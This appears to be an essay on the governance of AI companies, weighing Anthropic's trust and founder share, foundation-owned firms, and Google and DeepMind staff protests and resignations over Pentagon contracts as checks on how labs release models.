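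In the prospectus, Anthropic said it intends the trust to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise." The four trustees at the time of the listing were Neil Shah, who runs a global-health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four made his career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was one of its first trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

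That criticism is less serious because the trustees don't approve models. Their job is to choose directors and to notice when managers have stopped telling them the truth. A former central banker has probably had more practice than most researchers at making unpopular decisions while markets fall. But the directors they have chosen come from entertainment, finance and medicine. If neither the trustees nor these directors can judge a safety test, they have to rely on what Anthropic's managers tell them, and OpenAI's board came to distrust its chief executive on this kind of question.

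Frazier called the choice of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." That gamble has not yet been tested. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology-policy institute at Cornell, said in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

### The case against guardians whom investors can't remove

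In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School doubt that such bodies work at all. They call the trust and OpenAI's nonprofit self-appointed "mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a stated purpose. They argue that both companies have a built-in conflict, because each raises money from people who want profit and then lets others decide how much of it to sacrifice. They find only one earlier example, the independent board at Ben & Jerry's, which they say caused "double trouble" by hurting investors and achieving the opposite of its mission.

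The argument for letting investors remove a mission's guardian has some force. A guardian without shares loses nothing when the company gives up profit, and if nobody can dismiss him, he has little reason to check that the sacrifice is worth it. An owner who can't overrule him will look for a way around him, and may find one that leaves the mission worse off. If investors could remove him, he would have to explain himself and oppose only the decisions that mattered. Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's trust, which they considered removable.

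| | Did the guardians hurt investors? | Did they hurt the mission? | Could investors remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Probably, by an unknown amount | Yes, in the West Bank dispute | Not until Magnum limited their terms |
| OpenAI | For a few days | Probably, in 2023 | Not legally, but staff and Microsoft forced them out |
| Anthropic | No sign of it | No sign of it | Not without the founders |

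These companies offer only weak support for the claim that guardians hurt investors. Unilever suffered from the West Bank dispute, but it knew about the board's powers when it bought Ben & Jerry's, and it owned a successful brand for more than two decades. OpenAI's investors feared losing everything in November 2023. Four months later the company was worth about as much as before the crisis, and its value has since grown to several times that. Anthropic's investors have done extremely well.

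The claim about the mission fits two of the three companies better. Ben & Jerry's directors got the opposite of what they wanted in the West Bank, and OpenAI's directors lost their seats after dismissing Altman. But both boards failed in conflicts they had started with much stronger opponents, and neither failure shows what the board achieved the rest of the time. Ben & Jerry's campaigned under its board's protection for about 20 years. According to its chairman, OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models without conflict.

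Fried and Reiter's remedy is the least convincing part of their argument. In the two cases where the guardians lost their seats, investors may have benefited, but the mission ended up with less protection than before. OpenAI's new board later agreed to a restructuring that puts the mission first only on safety and security. Magnum pushed out the previous members of Ben & Jerry's board.

Trustees whom shareholders can remove are also weakest when the stakes are highest. Suppose Anthropic's trust delays a model and the delay costs shareholders 1% of the company's value, or about $15 billion. They will complain but probably leave the trustees alone. If stopping a more powerful model would cost them 30%, or $450 billion, nearly every shareholder has a reason to vote the trustees out. The most dangerous models may well be the most valuable, so the trustees would lose their power over the decisions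 the trust exists to make. Knowing this in advance, they might never try to stop such a model.

OpenAI's experience is evidence against this reply too, because directors whom no investor could legally remove were gone in five days. Giving guardians permanent legal tenure seems to protect them less than either side assumes.

Fried and Reiter dated their paper May 3, 2026, months before Anthropic's founders received the Class F share. Any rule that counts that share now gives the founders a veto over removing the trust, and if Mowshowitz is right, outside investors no longer have a part in the decision. The feature that made Anthropic's trust look better than OpenAI's nonprofit has therefore mostly gone. The founders can remove the trust with help, which might suit them but was not the remedy Fried and Reiter had in mind.

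### Do founders with extra votes do better?

If the trust can't outlast a determined group of founders, the next safeguard is the founders themselves. Many listed companies now give founders extra votes. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. According to his data, which Lichtenberg reports, technology companies with two or more classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market since 1980, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

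This doesn't mean that extra votes made the companies more successful. Investors accept weak voting rights when they badly want to own a company, so founders with the best prospects are the most likely to get extra votes. Three years is also short compared with how long founders can keep those votes. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste tracked the market values of such companies over a longer period. They found that these companies tend to be worth more than similar ones when they list and to lose that advantage as they age. A founder's judgment may be most valuable early on, while the extra votes protect the founder long after that judgment is out of date.

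The Class F share has no end date, and the youngest founders could hold it for decades. A founder who holds it after giving away most of his shares feels less financial pressure to sell a dangerous model, which is probably good for safety. But he also loses less money if his decisions ruin the company, and no shareholder can vote him out.

Extra votes do stop takeovers. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have more freedom to say no. At Anthropic, a bidder would also have to win over the founders.

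None of these studies measured whether founders with extra votes restrict what they sell, and the examples conflict. Ed Stack's family used its votes to keep guns off the shelves at Dick's while sales fell. Mark Zuckerberg used his votes to buy WhatsApp and put ads in it. Founder control lets founders do what they want at the time, and Anthropic's founders led the company both when it promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise.

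### Companies that foundations own

A founder who worries about her successors can give the company to a foundation. A foundation has no shareholders, its directors usually choose or help choose their own successors, and its charter typically makes the company hard to sell. Foundation ownership is fairly common in Germany and common in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk.

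The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in Jena in 1889, after the death of Carl Zeiss, his partner in the optics business, and soon transferred his own shares to it. Under the foundation's 1896 statute, no manager could earn more than ten times the average worker's pay, and employees had a right to paid vacations and pensions, which few German workers had. The foundation still owns Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. Abbe's restrictions were mostly about how Zeiss treated its workers and put few limits on what it sold. His arrangement protected the company from heirs and investors, but gave it little defense against governments. Under foundation ownership, Zeiss supplied the German military with periscopes, rangefinders and bombsights in two world wars, and used forced labor in the second. After 1945 the Soviet occupation dismantled much of the Jena factory, and East Germany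 took over what was left. American troops moved many of the company's scientists west, where they started again.

Novo Nordisk shows how a foundation can keep control of a company that raises money on the stock market. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the shares but has about 77% of the votes, because some of its shares carry extra votes. In 2025 the company lost ground to the American drugmaker Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price fell sharply. The foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, thought the company's board had reacted too slowly. In October, seven directors, including the company's chairman, announced they would leave, and Sørensen took over as chairman of the company. The foundation had used its votes to make the company sell its drugs more aggressively.

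Fried and Reiter's count of earlier guardians depends on how one classifies a company like Novo Nordisk. Outside investors own most of it but can't outvote a self-governing charitable foundation. The foundation also owns more than a quarter of the shares, so it loses a great deal of money when the company does badly. That gives it a reason to avoid financial sacrifices, whether they are pointless or necessary. Anthropic's trust owns no shares, so it doesn't have this incentive. OpenAI's Foundation is closer to Novo's, since it held about 26% of the company after the restructuring.

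Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor-clothing company Patagonia, gave it away in 2022, when it was worth about $3 billion. All the voting shares, 2% of the total, went to a trust that his family helps run. The other 98% went to a nonprofit that spends Patagonia's dividends, then about $100 million a year, on environmental causes. Like Anthropic, Patagonia separated voting power from the right to profits, but it has no outside investors who could object.

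| | Who has the votes? | What does that body own? | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Zeiss | The foundation | All of the parent company | None in the parent company |
| Novo Nordisk | The foundation (about 77%) | About 28% | Yes |
| Patagonia | A trust | 2%, with a nonprofit owning the rest | None |
| Anthropic | The founders; the trust elects four directors | The trust owns nothing | Yes |

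Patagonia had limited its sales before the transfer. In 2019 it stopped accepting some new corporate customers for its logo vests, which bankers liked to wear, and favored companies with better environmental records. Chouinard could impose this mild restraint because he owned the company. The new structure may preserve such decisions after him, but four years is too short a time to tell.

### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

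Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies for about three decades. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), which he wrote with Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn, compares Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies. Foundations kept their companies for much longer than other owners did, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and were more likely to survive. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote the survival figures from this research as about 60% after 40 years, against 10% for other companies. At a constant annual rate, that would mean losing about 1.3% of foundation-owned companies a year and 5.6% of the others.

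The gap is large, but ownership can't explain all of it. Founders usually wait until a company is established before giving it to a foundation, and by then it has survived the years in which most companies fail.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose every company, whoever owns it, has a 10% chance of closing in each of its first ten years and a 1.3% chance in each year after that. About 35% of companies reach their tenth birthday, and about 24% reach their fortieth. If some founders give their companies to foundations when the companies turn ten, about 68% of those companies reach 40. The foundation-owned companies appear almost three times as likely to reach 40, even though ownership has no effect in this example.

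Researchers can remove much of this bias by comparing companies of the same age and size, but they can't easily adjust for the founder's character. Someone who gives away a fortune to keep a company independent was probably running it cautiously already. The results also depend on how a study defines survival. If it counts a company as lost when a competitor buys and absorbs it, companies owned by foundations that can't sell will almost automatically have higher survival rates. WhatsApp has far more users than it had before Facebook bought it in 2014, but a study that defined survival as independence would count it as having failed that year.

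Foundation-owned companies last a long time, and their profits don't seem to be low. Earlier studies, including several by Thomsen, found them about as profitable on average as companies with ordinary investors. This is surprising, because nobody at a foundation gets rich when the company does well.

Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, looked for the reason in 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. They scored each one on "managerial distance", a measure of how separate the foundation was from the company. Companies that were more separate from their foundations performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that distance makes a foundation's directors think like outside investors, who judge managers mainly by results. Poor performance might also reduce the distance, since a foundation may get more involved when its company is in trouble.

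Foundation-owned companies may succeed partly because their owners care about profit much as other shareholders do. That would reassure a founder who fears that a foundation would ruin her company, but it would be less encouraging for one who wants the foundation to turn down profitable products.

A foundation-owned company's long life is weak evidence of restraint, because a company can last a century by avoiding debt, treating its engineers well and selling whatever its customers will buy. A charter that requires the foundation to preserve the company might even discourage restraint, since it gives the foundation a reason to drop any limit that threatens sales. Under foundation ownership, no investor can dismiss the directors for giving up revenue, but the directors still have to be willing to give it up, or the founder has to write the limit into the charter.

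Danish foundations have also kept businesses that make harmful products. Through their holding companies, they were among the main owners of Skandinavisk Tobakskompagni, which made Prince, one of Denmark's best-known cigarettes. In 2008 they sold the cigarette business to British American Tobacco, which continued to make cigarettes.

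## Whether to stay, threaten to leave or leave

Founders with enough votes can overrule people who disagree with them. An engineer or executive without votes who objects to a product can argue, threaten to resign, or resign. The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and trying to change the organization from inside.

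Hirschman noticed that when an organization gets worse, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, tend to leave first. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the customers who might have forced the state railway to improve had switched to trucks. If an AI company's most worried researchers resign, it may likewise face less internal criticism and be no safer. Resigning also doesn't protect a researcher from the harm she fears, because she still lives in a world that uses the technology.

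### When a threat to resign works

A threat to resign works if the firm believes it and if losing the person would cost more than giving way. Suppose that losing an engineer would cost a firm $50 million, that turning down a contract would cost it $20 million, and that managers see a 30% chance she means what she says:

30% × $50 million = $15 million, which is less than $20 million, so the firm signs the contract.

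If managers thought there was a 50% chance that an engineer would carry out her threat to leave, their expected loss would be $25 million and they should give way. She can make the threat more believable by getting another job offer first, or by having kept such a promise before. But managers may also fear that giving way once will invite more threats, which gives them a reason to refuse. She must also be willing to stay if she wins, since giving way won't keep someone who will leave anyway.

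### Hassabis's seat at the table

Demis Hassabis chose to stay at Google after the talks on DeepMind's independence failed. Turner quotes him as telling his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning without depending on anyone's good faith. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he would have a say when a safety question came up.

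Hassabis argued that people who fix rules years ahead will draw them in the wrong places. Someone the chief executive trusts can judge the actual case. The 2014 ban on military use supports him, because it was broad enough to cover truck repairs. Anthropic had a similar problem with its 2023 safety policy, whose danger thresholds proved very hard to test for. Hassabis also doubted that an oversight board would do the right thing in a crisis.

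But a trusted insider has influence only while the boss wants his advice, and Hassabis's position became less powerful when he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026. An insider may also hold back objections for fear of losing the boss's trust. Hirschman described this problem among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues treated them as the official doubters, listened politely and discounted their objections because everyone could predict them. The doubters stayed, telling themselves that the policy would be even worse without them.

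### Turner's attempt to stop the Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, started campaigning inside the company after Homeland Security officers killed two people in January 2026. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the department. When the Pentagon began demanding AI for any lawful use, he tried to keep Google from agreeing.

Turner guessed that Google would not much mind losing 100 ordinary engineers but might give way to keep a few it could hardly replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of Gemini, who had signed the pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. Turner organized a petition in which about 250 colleagues asked Dean to oppose the deal, and persuaded him to sign a court brief backing Anthropic. The two had lunch in March. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to resign if Google signed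 the deal, and thinks the pledge required him to.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for Google to offer the Pentagon. It would have ruled out weapons that choose targets without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defense. A seven-member review body under the chief scientist, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts. Its reviews could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Executives could still have overruled the reviewers, but Google would have had to disclose when they did in a yearly report to its AI staff.

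Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner, though more junior staff reviewed it. A few weeks later, at 11:45 one night, Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed the contract. Its limits on weapons and surveillance did not bind the Pentagon. Turner left on June 9 without another job.

Turner doubts that the people at the table will ever win a binding term if they could not win one in so clear a case. He also argues that anyone who signs a pledge and then stays silently while the company crosses the line teaches companies to ignore the next pledge. In the invented example above, if broken pledges lower managers' estimate from 50% to 30%, the next engineer's threat fails even if she means it. Turner thinks signers should explain how staying fits the pledge, say they no longer hold it,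 or quit.

### What Turner can't know

Turner says he is "comfortable guessing" that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would contain some binding terms. The inference is weak, because Dean may have made the threat and Google may have decided that the Pentagon's punishment would hurt it more than losing him. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule also left little room for binding limits, although OpenAI may have obtained one. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but says Google could then have turned down the contract.

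Neither Dean nor Hassabis seems to have answered Turner in public. In April a Google spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Her statement closely follows the contract's wording and doesn't address the complaint that this wording isn't binding.

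Turner also criticized people outside Google. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed at a conference that, if time allowed, he would seek a statement from the association he leads and a poll of its members. Neither appeared. The association's director told Turner that it could not act before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, two days later. That is a fair excuse for missing the deadline, but the association had another two months before Google signed.

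According to Axios, Google said Dean's departure in August was unconnected to Hassabis's move. No public evidence ties Dean's departure to the Pentagon contract. Turner wrote that Dean had honored his pledge by leaving, whatever his reason. Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's other technical co-lead, left with him, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*.

Peers reports in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Google's shares fell 4% on the news. That is roughly $140 billion for a company worth about $3.5 trillion. Investors were also reacting to Hassabis's move, and perhaps to other news, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Dean. But even 1% of it would be $1.4 billion, seven times the Pentagon contract's maximum value. Turner was probably right that Dean had great leverage, but it is much less clear whether he had enough to outweigh the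 risk of a government blacklisting.

Outsiders also can't know what harm Dean or Hassabis prevented in private. An executive who talks Pichai out of a bad project usually can't boast about it without losing the trust that made it possible, so outsiders can't judge his influence from his silence. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone contest after an ethics review suggests that some internal objections succeed. An insider could at least guard against fooling herself by writing down, before she takes the job, which decisions would make her resign, and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

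### Why Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Employees can also object together, as about 4,000 at Google did in 2018 when they signed a petition against Project Maven. Several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

The protest restrained Google more than it restrained the military, which continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. But the protest affected Google's reputation for years. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven.

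The 2026 letter against classified work had about a thousand signatures. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 and 190,000 by 2026, so the share who signed fell from about 4.7% to 0.5%.

Layoffs and the closing of internal forums made it harder for staff to organize. Nolan reports other reasons why staff had little leverage. Companies wanted to move money from salaries to AI and hoped that AI would replace some engineers, which made losing staff look less harmful. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted the same terms.

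The biggest change was probably in how much a company risked by giving in to its employees. Maven was reportedly worth less than $20 million to Google at first, and nobody threatened to blacklist the company for dropping it. After what happened to Anthropic in 2026, even a petition as large as the one in 2018 might have failed.

OpenAI's staff had somewhat more success that spring. After the company made its own Pentagon deal, employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan. The boycott presumably helped, since a company can ignore a petition more easily than a loss of sales. Altman could also ask for better wording without giving up the contract, whereas Google's staff wanted their company to refuse the work.

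### A union at DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff tried to make their protest more permanent by asking Google in May to recognize two unions, Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. They wanted Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. One of the unions said 98% of its members who voted had backed the bid. Google replied that staff as a whole had not voted, which is a fair point because union members are the people most likely to want a union.

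Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that can order a ballot. The organizers expect a ballot within months, and it would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people.

Winning the ballot would not let staff veto a contract. DeepMind argues that they could bargain only over hours and holiday pay, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). British law mostly supports the company. When the committee imposes union recognition, the employer must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but can refuse to negotiate over anything else. Staff might find it easier to win a right to refuse certain work than to end a military contract, because that right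 concerns their own duties.

A union could still make threats more believable. An engineer who plans to resign with nine colleagues can't be sure they will follow her, and managers can offer a few of them large bonuses to stay. Each person gives up less by striking, since strikers expect to return to work. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the campaign, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because its researchers are hard to replace. Those researchers may have more leverage than Google's staff as a whole, at least until AI can do more of their work.

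Individual resignations did not change the contract. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, called his departure "unavoidable" (Collins, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

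Liguori did win a concession for her former colleagues. Her employment agreement barred her from disparaging Google for the rest of her life, but she criticized it anyway. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that by early November a Google executive had told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticized it after leaving. Google kept its military contracts, but employees who resign over them can now explain why with less fear of a lawsuit.

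### Founders who left to start again

Dario Amodei has argued that people who disagree with a company's direction should build their own company instead of fighting over someone else's. He and his colleagues did this when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Others later left OpenAI and Google to found companies with different protections.

| Firm | Founder's previous firm | Protection chosen | What happened next |
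|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, a trust and later a controlling founders' share | Dropped its promise to pause; went public in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion |
| Inflection (2022) | Google | Public benefit corporation | Microsoft hired its founder and most of its staff in 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI | No products until the final one | Lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025; still had no product late that year |
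| Thinking Machines (2025) | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, with extra board votes for the founder | Began selling in October 2025; several co-founders left |

After leaving OpenAI in May 2024, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe AI far more capable than people, so they would have no customers to please. Investors still valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025. The company has no publicly known trust or nonprofit to enforce the plan, so the plan depends on Sutskever's control and his investors' patience.

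A company without products still has to compete for staff. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, then hired the startup's chief executive, Gross, and Sutskever took over his job. That November, Sutskever said he might release some AI earlier after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. The argument is reasonable, but it would also appeal to investors.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. She reportedly has more votes on its board than all the other directors combined, which would prevent them from dismissing her as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. She raised $2 billion before she had a product, then began selling a service that helps customers adapt existing AI models. Her control of the board did not keep her colleagues from leaving. One co-founder joined Meta, and others returned to OpenAI in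 January 2026.

Mustafa Suleyman's company, Inflection, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 for a friendly chatbot called Pi, but it could not match its larger competitors' income or computing power. When Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff, it reportedly also paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's technology. Inflection still had a legal duty to the public, but most of the people who could have acted on it now worked for Microsoft. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. Suleyman later began leading a Microsoft team that aims to build superintelligence, and said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control. Microsoft's chief executive and board will decide whether it keeps that promise.

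### Does leaving make the race worse?

The obvious objection to founding a safer company is that it takes cautious people out of an existing lab and gives every lab another competitor. Musk and others founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its leaders. The industry now has three leading labs, each afraid of falling behind the other two. OpenAI also lost people who might have changed it from inside. When its directors dismissed Altman, they reportedly asked Amodei to replace him, and he declined.

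Anthropic's defenders reply that a new company can set standards that others copy. OpenAI, for example, adopted a similar safety framework and promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators. A cautious company also gives worried researchers somewhere to go, which makes their threats to leave other labs more believable. Jan Leike of OpenAI's Superalignment team moved to Anthropic in 2024. But if most of these researchers move to Anthropic, the other labs lose their best critics, as Nigeria's railway did.

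Competitors have mostly copied practices that required little sacrifice. None of the other leading labs joined Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms. But if the Amodeis had stayed at OpenAI, Altman would have made the decision, and there might have been no refusal.

The objection is strongest against founders who must sell advanced AI to pay for their research, such as Anthropic's. They probably sped up the race, and it is hard to say whether the standards they spread have made up for that. The objection is much weaker against people who leave without starting a competitor, as Turner and Paul Christiano did. Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee now gives him more formal power over OpenAI's models than he had when he worked there.
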